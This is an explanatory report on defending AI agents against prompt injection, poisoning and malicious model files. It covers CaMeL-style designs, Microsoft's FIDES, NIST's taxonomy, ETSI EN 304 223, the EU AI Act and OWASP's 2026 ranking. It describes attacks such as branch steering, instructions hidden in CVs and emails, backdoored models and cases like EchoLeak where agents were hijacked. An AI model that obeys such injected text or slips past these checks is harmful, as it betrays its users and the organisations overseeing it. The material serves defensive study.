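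They also proved that this weakness exists in any system of two or more agents that assign work to each other in this way, as long as one of their tools returns untrusted data and users can ask for one agent's results to go into another's instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. It stopped the few attacks that had still worked, but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

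A fixed plan poorly suits agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

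More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. The researchers describe branch steering, in which a web page shows something false, such as an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, to make the agent carry out a planned step in the wrong place. The agent never leaves its plan, so control-flow integrity does not prevent this. Policies don't help much either, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

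Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path it could take, then uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. A company might require that an agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after hours of work, whereas CaMeLoT detects it at the start and has the planning model fix the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the run as a whole, such as a requirement that the agent close every ticket it opens. Because it assumes that a loop might repeat any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

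Garby and colleagues addressed the missing proof by designing a small programming language for agents and giving a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL did without policies, even though their agent's checks were always on. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file.

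The agent remains useful partly because of an exception called endorsement, which lets a plan mark specific untrusted data as acceptable. Without endorsement, the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks but blocked the payment attack. The planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any outside text, so an attacker's text cannot influence that decision. The model can still endorse too much, however, and the proof does not establish whether an endorsement was appropriate.

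### Products that use these ideas

Microsoft has gone furthest in making origin tracking usable for ordinary developers. Unlike CaMeL, its system, FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose its next action after each result. FIDES gives everything the model has read so far two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for how confidential it is. When the agent combines data, the result gets the strictest label of each kind.

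Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software stops the agent from sending the figures to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

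FIDES has been part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, since May 2026. By default it hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model process it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental and lists several limitations. The most serious is that FIDES treats data from any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label loses the protection without warning. Another is that once untrusted text enters the main model's input, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text, which can block a lot of harmless work.

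GitHub's command-line coding assistant has similar support, but users must turn it on and it covers only some tools. In independent work, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced the FIDES policy and another based on the origin of data. Both kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo below 1%.

Other companies have adopted parts of the idea. Google uses a separate model, which never receives untrusted content, to check the actions of its Chrome browsing agent. Chrome restricts the agent to websites relevant to its task. The checking model can still misjudge an action, so it is a weaker protection than a fixed rule.

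OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT gives up more usefulness for a simpler protection. It turns off tools an attacker could use to send data out and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Willison (2026) welcomed its release to personal accounts in June because it removes one part of the lethal trifecta. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users also lose agent mode and deep research. OpenAI says that most people do not need Lockdown Mode and that data could still leak through connected apps. Injected text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong.

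## NIST's attack taxonomy and draft security controls

A company defending an AI system needs a list of possible attacks, such as poisoned web pages and malicious emails, and a set of safeguards to check its system against. NIST published the current edition of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025 and is still drafting the safeguards.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

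Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into two classes. Predictive AI makes classifications or estimates, such as whether an email is spam or when a machine will break down. Generative AI produces text, images and other content. Predictive AI gets less public attention, but most industrial applications still used it when the taxonomy came out.

One weakness particular to predictive systems is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. An attacker could, for example, change a stop sign so that a car's vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The taxonomy covers data poisoning and model poisoning for both predictive and generative AI, but prompt injection only for generative AI.

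Within each class, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or after release. They then give each attack an identifier. Codes that start with NISTAML.01 concern availability, .02 integrity, .03 privacy, .04 misuse and .05 the supply chain. The index of attacks on generative AI includes these five:

| Attack | Identifier | Where the index lists it |
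|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity, privacy |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |

The codes help people in different organisations check that they mean the same attack, but using them takes some care. Data poisoning has an availability code even when the attacker wants to violate integrity. Model poisoning has three codes across the two classes: .011 for availability, .026 for integrity and .051 for the supply chain. A company that searched its incident records for only one of these could miss incidents recorded under the other two.

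### Mitigations and their limits

For each group of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues describe mitigations (measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful) and their limitations.

| Attack | Mitigation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check downloads against hashes; filter the data | Poison may be very hard to find in a large dataset |
| Model poisoning | Look inside the model for signs of a backdoor | Ordinary scanning is not enough, and better methods are still at the proposal stage |
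| Direct prompt injection | Have a second model watch for harmful requests | Attackers can fool the second model too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the first |
| Indirect prompt injection | Train the model to rank its sources; mark or filter outside text | No current method stops every technique |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | Limit queries and watch for suspicious ones | A determined attacker with enough resources can get around this |
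| Membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) | Differential privacy | Strong settings make the model less accurate |

Differential privacy has the most precise guarantee of these. Developers add random noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one person's record. A setting called ε limits this dependence. In the basic version of the definition, seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the data by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. Vassilev and colleagues report an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US census, which makes the factor more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

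The actual protection may be much better, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring it, for instance by planting recognisable records in the training data and testing whether an attacker can detect them.

Most other mitigations have no mathematical guarantee. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that new attacks may defeat them. Later the same year, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences this way. According to the taxonomy, a company may also have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness, or the reverse. The PIGuard filter, for example, resisted adaptive attacks best but nearly halved the number of tasks an agent could finish.

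Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the whole application on the assumption that some prompt injection attacks will succeed. One of their examples is using several language models with different permissions, as in Willison's dual-model design.

### Where the three weaknesses enter a company's system

In the taxonomy's reference architecture, an orchestration library connects the model to outside data sources and applications. The only attacks marked on the diagram are prompt injection and jailbreaking. The diagram shows a system that is already running, so it leaves out the training data and the model file.

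A companion diagram covers the earlier steps, in which a company defines its problem, chooses a model, adapts it and builds it into an application. All three weaknesses can be located on the two diagrams.

| Weakness | When it enters | Where it enters | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Before the company chooses a model, or when it fine-tunes one | The model | Everything the model writes, perhaps only after a trigger |
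| Code in a model file | When engineers load the model they have chosen | The computer that loads the model, which is not on the diagram | That computer and whatever it can reach |
| Injected instructions | While the application is running | Outside data sources, then the model's input | The model's answers, and any application it can call |

In the email assistant, for example, a stranger's message sits in an outside data source until the orchestration library fetches it and adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the message's instructions, it writes a command, which the library passes to the mail application. The library therefore handles the attack twice, first as model input and then as model output. CaMeL's interpreter and Microsoft's FIDES both run their checks at this point.

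Vassilev and colleagues warn in particular about a model's output, which developers may use to fill part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. EchoLeak depended on the first use, because the employee's software automatically loaded an address that Copilot had written.

Checks in the orchestration library would also limit what a model with a backdoor could do, but they would not stop malicious code in a model file, because that code runs before the library has anything to check.

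### What changed between the 2023 and 2025 editions

The previous edition, dated 2023 but published in January 2024, has a section on deserialisation flaws. In it, Vassilev and colleagues warn that models saved in pickle, PyTorch, Joblib, NumPy or TensorFlow formats can run arbitrary code when someone loads them. They recommend regular scanning and safer formats such as safetensors.

Their inclusion of NumPy seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who consider that format safe from code injection. The two probably differ because NumPy files can contain pickled objects, which the library has not loaded since 2019 unless the user allows it.

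The 2025 edition has no section on deserialisation. Its supply-chain chapter covers data poisoning and model poisoning, and still mentions scanning model files but names no safer format. Vassilev and colleagues say they cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave the rest to traditional cybersecurity. The 2023 edition had already excluded attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on, so the newer edition applies much the same boundary more strictly.

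The boundary is reasonable, since a malicious pickle file would be just as dangerous if it contained no model. But it makes the taxonomy incomplete as a checklist, because malicious code in a model file has no identifier. The closest match is the supply-chain group, and the chapter on predictive AI mentions only briefly that a supplier might add malicious code to a model.

The taxonomy also leaves flaws in AI libraries, stolen passwords and poorly protected servers to ordinary software security. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with flaws in dataset-processing software, would fall mostly outside it. In the Cline case, the taxonomy has an identifier for the injected instruction but not for the exposed publishing credential. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that companies do best to consider the whole attack surface at once.

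The 2025 edition also replaced the goal of "abuse" with the narrower "misuse". Abuse included using a model to promote hate speech, whether or not its owner had tried to prevent that. Misuse requires the attacker to get around a restriction, so producing hate speech with a completely unrestricted model is not misuse.

### From attacks to safeguards

The taxonomy does not set priorities. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the organisation and the application. NIST is working on two further sets of guidance, one fairly general and one detailed, to help companies decide what to do.

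The general one builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that groups the security outcomes an organisation should aim for under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile sets priorities among these outcomes for a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area is mainly about weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

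The detailed guidance builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can use an account. An overlay is a selection of controls adapted to one kind of system, and NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
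- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- developing AI models.

NIST (2026) set out its method in an outline for a workshop in January. It first matches attacks in the taxonomy to controls that would help against them, then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and finally adapts the selected controls to the use in question. NIST assumes that the organisation has adopted its "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure could cause serious but not catastrophic harm.

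Since the method starts from the taxonomy, an attack missing from the taxonomy could be missing from the overlays too. NIST seems unlikely to miss malicious model files altogether, because its list of further candidate controls includes general protection against malicious code, integrity checks, and checks on where a component came from. It is still unclear whether the overlays will include a specific warning about pickle.

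### Three controls from the January outline

The outline covers predictive AI and has two example applications. In one, a company predicts equipment failures from sensor data. In the other, it screens job applicants' CVs and updates the model after interviews and hires. The recruitment system is more exposed because strangers write the CVs it processes and may also influence its later training data.

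NIST works through 11 sample controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline, and lists 48 more for possible inclusion. It did not change the formal requirement of any of the 11. It added a discussion of how each control applies to AI, and for one it also specified when to carry out the control. An organisation could therefore meet the formal requirement of a baseline control without doing anything new for its AI system, unless an assessor took the discussion into account.

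**Least privilege (AC-06)** is in the baseline, and NIST extends it from people to the software around a model. The training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring tools should each have their own identity, with access only to the datasets, model files and computers they need. An attacker who took over the account that screens CVs could not use that account to alter the training data. NIST links the control to the identifiers for data poisoning and for model poisoning aimed at availability. The same restrictions would make it harder to plant a backdoor, but NIST has not linked the control to the separate identifier for that attack, so its matching of controls to attacks is not yet complete.

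NIST adds a schedule to the control for **vulnerability monitoring and scanning (RA-05)**. It suggests scanning when a system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The scans should include machine learning libraries, which change often, and model files. This would help a company find an outdated version of PyTorch with a known flaw in its restricted loading mode.

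NIST also links RA-05 to targeted poisoning and model poisoning, but a vulnerability scanner is unlikely to detect either. It compares software with a list of known flaws, and poisoned weights are not on any such list.

**Detecting unauthorised commands (SI-03(08))** is not in the baseline, so most organisations would be adding it. NIST wants software to examine incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Even a command that could not run is worth detecting, because the attacker may use the system's response to improve the next attempt. David C gives similar advice about logging an agent's failed tool calls.

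The comparison with SQL injection works for a predictive model, which does not follow instructions in a CV, though the database behind it might execute them. Copying the control unchanged into the overlay for generative AI would be a mistake, because injected instructions do not have to look like system commands.

### Delays and a change of name

NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the overview and the predictive AI overlay to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists no draft newer than the January outline, although NIST updated the page on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

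NIST scheduled predictive AI first, generative AI second and agents last. Starting with predictive AI makes sense because so many companies use it, but this order leaves companies that use language models to read text from strangers with no NIST overlay to follow, not even an outline. EchoLeak and the Cline release both involved such systems.

The Cyber AI Profile is also still a preliminary draft. The comment period ended on 30 January, and NIST (2026) arranged online sessions in the spring to discuss the next version. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, covers the January discussions. Among other things, participants said that AI terminology needed to be consistent and asked how stable the profile would be over time. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

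The "SI" in both projects' new names stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

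In October, NIST renamed its overlays project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS. The five planned uses have not changed. The new name is confusing because people in the field generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while NIST now uses "Predictive SI" on its page for a category that includes software for screening CVs.

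NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the taxonomy, the preliminary profile and the January outline still say "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State Department and Department of Energy websites also use both terms. Anyone looking for NIST's drafts will need to search for both terms.

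## ETSI EN 304 223 and European legal requirements

NIST is still drafting its controls, but Europe has a finished standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets minimum security requirements for AI systems, including those built on language models. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards.

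EN 304 223 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 15 of the Act contains a cybersecurity rule that covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and it does not apply yet.

### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as a voluntary code that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed with the National Cyber Security Centre. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out the plan to submit the code and an implementation guide to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and the guide as a report, TR 104 128, a month later.

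National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then reviewed the specification, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. Some of the wording still reflects the standard's British origin, such as the definition of an end-user, which refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code".

Each national standards body had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The deadline placed no duty on companies.

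### Principles, roles and two verbs

ETSI arranges 13 principles in five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff about AI threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform and support users |
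| Maintenance | Supply updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

Most duties fall on three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. The company with the email assistant has all three because it fine-tuned an open model and runs it on its own mailboxes. But it had no say over the original pre-training data. The model's first developer chose that data and may not have known about the standard.

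The principles contain 72 provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can decline. By a simple count, 49 of the 72 contain at least one "shall". The requirements don't bind a company that has neither claimed to follow the standard nor promised a customer that it would.

### The provisions that bear on the three weaknesses

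Six provisions matter most for poisoned data, malicious model files and injected instructions.

| Provision | What it asks for | Strength | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers publish hashes of the model components they release | Shall | Altered model files |
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it | Shall | Poisoned data |
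| 5.2.4-2.1 | The record includes at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time | Should | Poisoned data |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall | Poisoned or faulty models |
| 5.1.2-6 | The system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs, after a risk assessment | Shall | Injected instructions |
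| 5.2.4-3 | Developers log changes to system prompts and other settings | Should | Altered instructions |

ETSI overstates the protection hashes provide when it says they let recipients verify a component's authenticity. An attacker who controls the download page can replace the hashes, and the standard does not require signatures. No provision specifically requires recipients to compare the hashes, although a broader one requires companies to have some way of authenticating their assets. The hash requirement also covers only model components, so the curator of an image dataset could meet it while publishing a list of five billion image URLs without hashes for any of the images.

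The record-keeping provisions are meant to help developers clean up after an attack. ETSI expects them to discover poisoned data "after training (if at all)". If someone buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, a developer who recorded the address and date of each download can tell whether its copy predates the sale. But ETSI only recommends recording the address and date. A developer could arguably meet the record-keeping requirement by naming the public dataset it used, which would not show whether its copy predates the sale. Records also help only once somebody notices the attack, which may never happen with 250 poisoned documents scattered across the web.

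Fresh evaluations would expose a model that performs worse than advertised. They would probably miss a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as a clean one on general benchmarks. Code hidden in a pickle file would run before the evaluation began. A separate provision requires isolated development environments with least privilege, which would limit the damage.

The permissions requirement is the strongest of the six against prompt injection because it works even when nobody notices the attack. Cline would have had trouble meeting it, since an agent that sorts bug reports hardly needs to run commands. The requirement would have helped less against EchoLeak, because Copilot needed access to an employee's mail and files to do its job. A company could fully comply and still have an assistant that reads strangers' messages alongside confidential documents. Meta's Rule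 of Two is stricter here because it covers dangerous combinations of permissions even when each permission is necessary.

A log of prompt changes would help a company notice that someone had rewritten the assistant's system prompt or, as in the GGUF campaign, its chat template. It would not record an injected email, which leaves the system prompt unchanged. To investigate one, the company would need the logs of system and user actions that another provision requires. The standard is also slightly inconsistent, because it only recommends logging prompt changes, while provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail that covers the management of prompts.

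### What the standard leaves out

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. None of the 72 provisions refers to it. The provision on threat modelling lists data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference as examples of attacks to consider. A company could analyse all three carefully and still overlook malicious instructions in its incoming email.

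Prompt injection falls under a more general requirement that developers and operators ensure their systems withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. A malicious email fits that definition. No current email assistant could meet this requirement if it is read literally. Contestants in NIST's competition hijacked agents running on every model they were given. ETSI concedes in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies, but it does not say how much resistance is enough.

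Model files get even less attention. No provision mentions file formats or the possibility that loading a model could run code, so engineers would have to infer the danger from general duties to secure the supply chain and assess outside components. The omission is odd because the standard's reference list includes the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, the one that warned about pickle and recommended safetensors.

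### How far the companion guide fills the gaps

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) suggests how four kinds of organisation might meet each provision: one that runs a chatbot on another company's model, one that adapts an open model to detect fraud, one that sells access to its own large model, and a small team that releases an open model.

In the guide's chatbot example, the owner tests for prompt injection through instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs, and includes such attacks in its yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. If the chatbot summarises documents, the developers warn the operators that it may be vulnerable, so that the operators can check the files. The guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for recruitment and a low risk for summarising internal documents. The high rating fits David C's example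 of the CV with a hidden line. The low rating is justified only if every document is internal, and Copilot's searches of company material also returned email from outside the company.

Most of the guide's technical advice is to check input through validation, sanitisation and guardrails. Nasr and colleagues later showed how easily an adaptive attacker can get past such checks. The guide does not describe any design like CaMeL.

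Its advice on permissions is better. ETSI warns that an attacker can force an agent to take actions. It suggests listing all the agent's connections, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do to the organisation with the same access. This resembles NCC Group's advice to treat the model as a potential attacker. Under the guide, staff also approve a chatbot's riskier actions in advance, while minor ones, such as booking an appointment, only need to be easy to cancel.

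In several places, mostly in the fraud-detection example, the guide recommends scanning model files for "serialization attacks". It never explains the term or mentions pickle, safetensors or restricted loading, so a reader who does not already know about the problem learns only that a scanner exists for it. The guide also suggests that a team releasing an open model post the file hashes on the model hub, its own website and its code repository, so that an attacker would have to change all three.

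The standard lets a company use an undocumented model if it writes down its reasons, assesses the risk and adds safeguards. The fraud-detection company, for example, finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival model, but its developer cannot supply documentation. The guide's safeguards include a scan for serialisation attacks, tests with manipulated inputs, a gradual rollout on low-risk cases, and a contract with former members of the team that built the model. These precautions are sensible, and the scan might well catch malicious code. But an attacker who wanted banks to adopt a backdoored fraud detector would make it very good at everything else, and a trial on ordinary transactions would be unlikely to include the trigger.

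The guide offers examples but adds no requirements, so it cannot formally close the standard's gaps. ETSI (2026) has announced a further report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI. The listed topics are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality, copyright and other intellectual property, and do not include prompt injection.

### How a company would prove that it complies

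The guide does not explain how to verify compliance. ETSI left that to TS 104 216, which is meant to describe how to evaluate a system against the provisions of EN 304 223. wired-gov reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development. EN 304 223 lists it as useful reading but does not require it for compliance.

Some provisions are much easier to assess than others. An assessor can check in minutes whether a developer published hashes, but testing whether a system withstands adversarial attacks requires choosing the attacks, deciding how many attempts to allow and setting a pass mark. If the assessor replays a fixed list of old attacks, a weak system may pass. The value of a claim to follow EN 304 223 will therefore depend heavily on how assessors run these tests under TS 104 216 or whatever method they use instead.

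Customers may start asking for proof of compliance before any official scheme exists. The standard requires a company that uses an outside provider to investigate that provider, and recommends making sure the provider also follows the standard. The guide suggests asking cloud and model providers for evidence. If a customer writes these terms into a contract, the supplier's legal duty to meet them comes from the contract rather than the standard.

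### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, and the duty to comply falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and sells or uses it under its own name. The system has to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

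- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, here meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The Act sets no numerical standard, such as a maximum attack success rate. The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks.

Injected instructions are missing from this list as well. They could count as inputs designed to make the model err, although the Act's labels for that category, "adversarial examples" and "model evasion", come from work on classifiers. The general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs is a firmer basis for covering injected instructions, because an attacker who puts them in an email is trying to alter those outputs.

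The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A provider of CV-screening software would therefore have to deal with hidden instructions in CVs. An ordinary email assistant, Copilot in its usual role and Cline's agent would probably not be high-risk, so Article 15 would not have applied to the best-documented prompt injection cases. Other laws, such as data protection rules, might have applied.

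### When the duty begins

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

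The amendments took machinery out of the full high-risk regime because applying the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation together could create overlaps, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation.

Lawmakers wanted the delay so that the necessary standards and other support would be ready first, according to a statement on the political deal reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

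### The standard meant to support Article 15

ETSI describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and much of the standard's advice would help a provider prepare. But it is not the one lawmakers were waiting for, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

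European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements that it covers. Providers may comply in another way, so even a harmonised standard is voluntary. The draft intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised standards bodies, issued in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

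The draft follows the law closely, with separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15. It also has a clause on what adversarial tests should assume about the attacker's knowledge, an issue on which many published defences failed. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

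The draft covers threats to generative AI in one clause of about a page at most, without the five-part treatment. It also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits an altered stop sign much better than an email containing instructions. Malicious code in a model file probably falls outside the draft's scope, because CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, much as NIST does in its taxonomy. Providers would still have to deal with such files under the Act's broader requirement for an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

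These details may change. The draft carries a warning that it may not yet be called a European Standard, and a notice from the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), invited public comments until 15 July. If the final version is not ready by December 2027, Article 15 will apply to Annex III systems anyway. A provider could then offer its work on EN 304 223 as evidence, but would have to show that it meets the law without relying on the presumption.

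## The OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and Google SAIF frameworks

While NIST's overlays and the European standard for Article 15 remain unfinished, companies that want practical advice often turn to three free frameworks, written largely by people who build or defend AI systems. The frameworks cover many of the same weaknesses but suggest different starting points. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks the ten risks it considers most important for application builders. The US research organisation MITRE catalogues what attackers do at each stage of an attack. Google maps risks and safeguards onto the parts of an AI system.

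### How OWASP compiles its ranking

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of risks to web applications. It has published a Top 10 for language-model applications since 2023, and the current edition, version 1.0, is dated 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it.

In earlier editions of the OWASP list, practitioners' votes alone decided the order. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and used software to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time there had been enough data to affect the result. According to Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, the vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

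| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaching someone who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised data, models or tools from outside |
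| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Manipulated data or fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs, overload the service or copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search that selects documents for the model |
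| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it |

The weights do not fully explain this order. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked about the same in the votes and the incidents, would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP probably averaged scores of some kind instead, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a low incident count.

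### Why the votes and incidents disagree

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting prompt injection so hard that few clear cases reach a public database, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

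The data cannot support Invicti's conclusion, because the record would be just as short if attacks were rare or went unnoticed as it would be if defenders usually stopped them. The adaptive tests of 2025 also make the conclusion doubtful, since published defences mostly failed against serious attacks. Proofpoint's explanation, that most criminals have not yet needed the technique, fits the record at least as well.

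How OWASP sorted the incidents could matter too. EchoLeak, for example, combined prompt injection, disclosure of private data and an automatically loaded web address (which the 2026 edition treats as improper output handling). If the sorting software gave each incident only one category, it could have put a case like this under any of the three.

Misinformation, by contrast, did poorly in the vote but was among the most common problems in the incident records, so it ended up seventh. Invicti suggests that practitioners still think of a chatbot user believing a wrong answer, while companies now let models' answers trigger actions in other software.

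### What OWASP advises on the three weaknesses

OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Like David C, OWASP wants developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. Much of its practical advice therefore comes under excessive agency. It recommends fewer tools with narrower permissions, and a fixed set of rules that checks each privileged action just before it runs, much as CaMeL's interpreter does.

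The supply chain entry covers malicious pickle files, adapters (small files that modify a model), and services that convert models between formats. The 2026 edition adds models whose stated identity is false. A model's documentation describes its origin but cannot prove it, so Respan's summary gives more weight to hashes and signatures.

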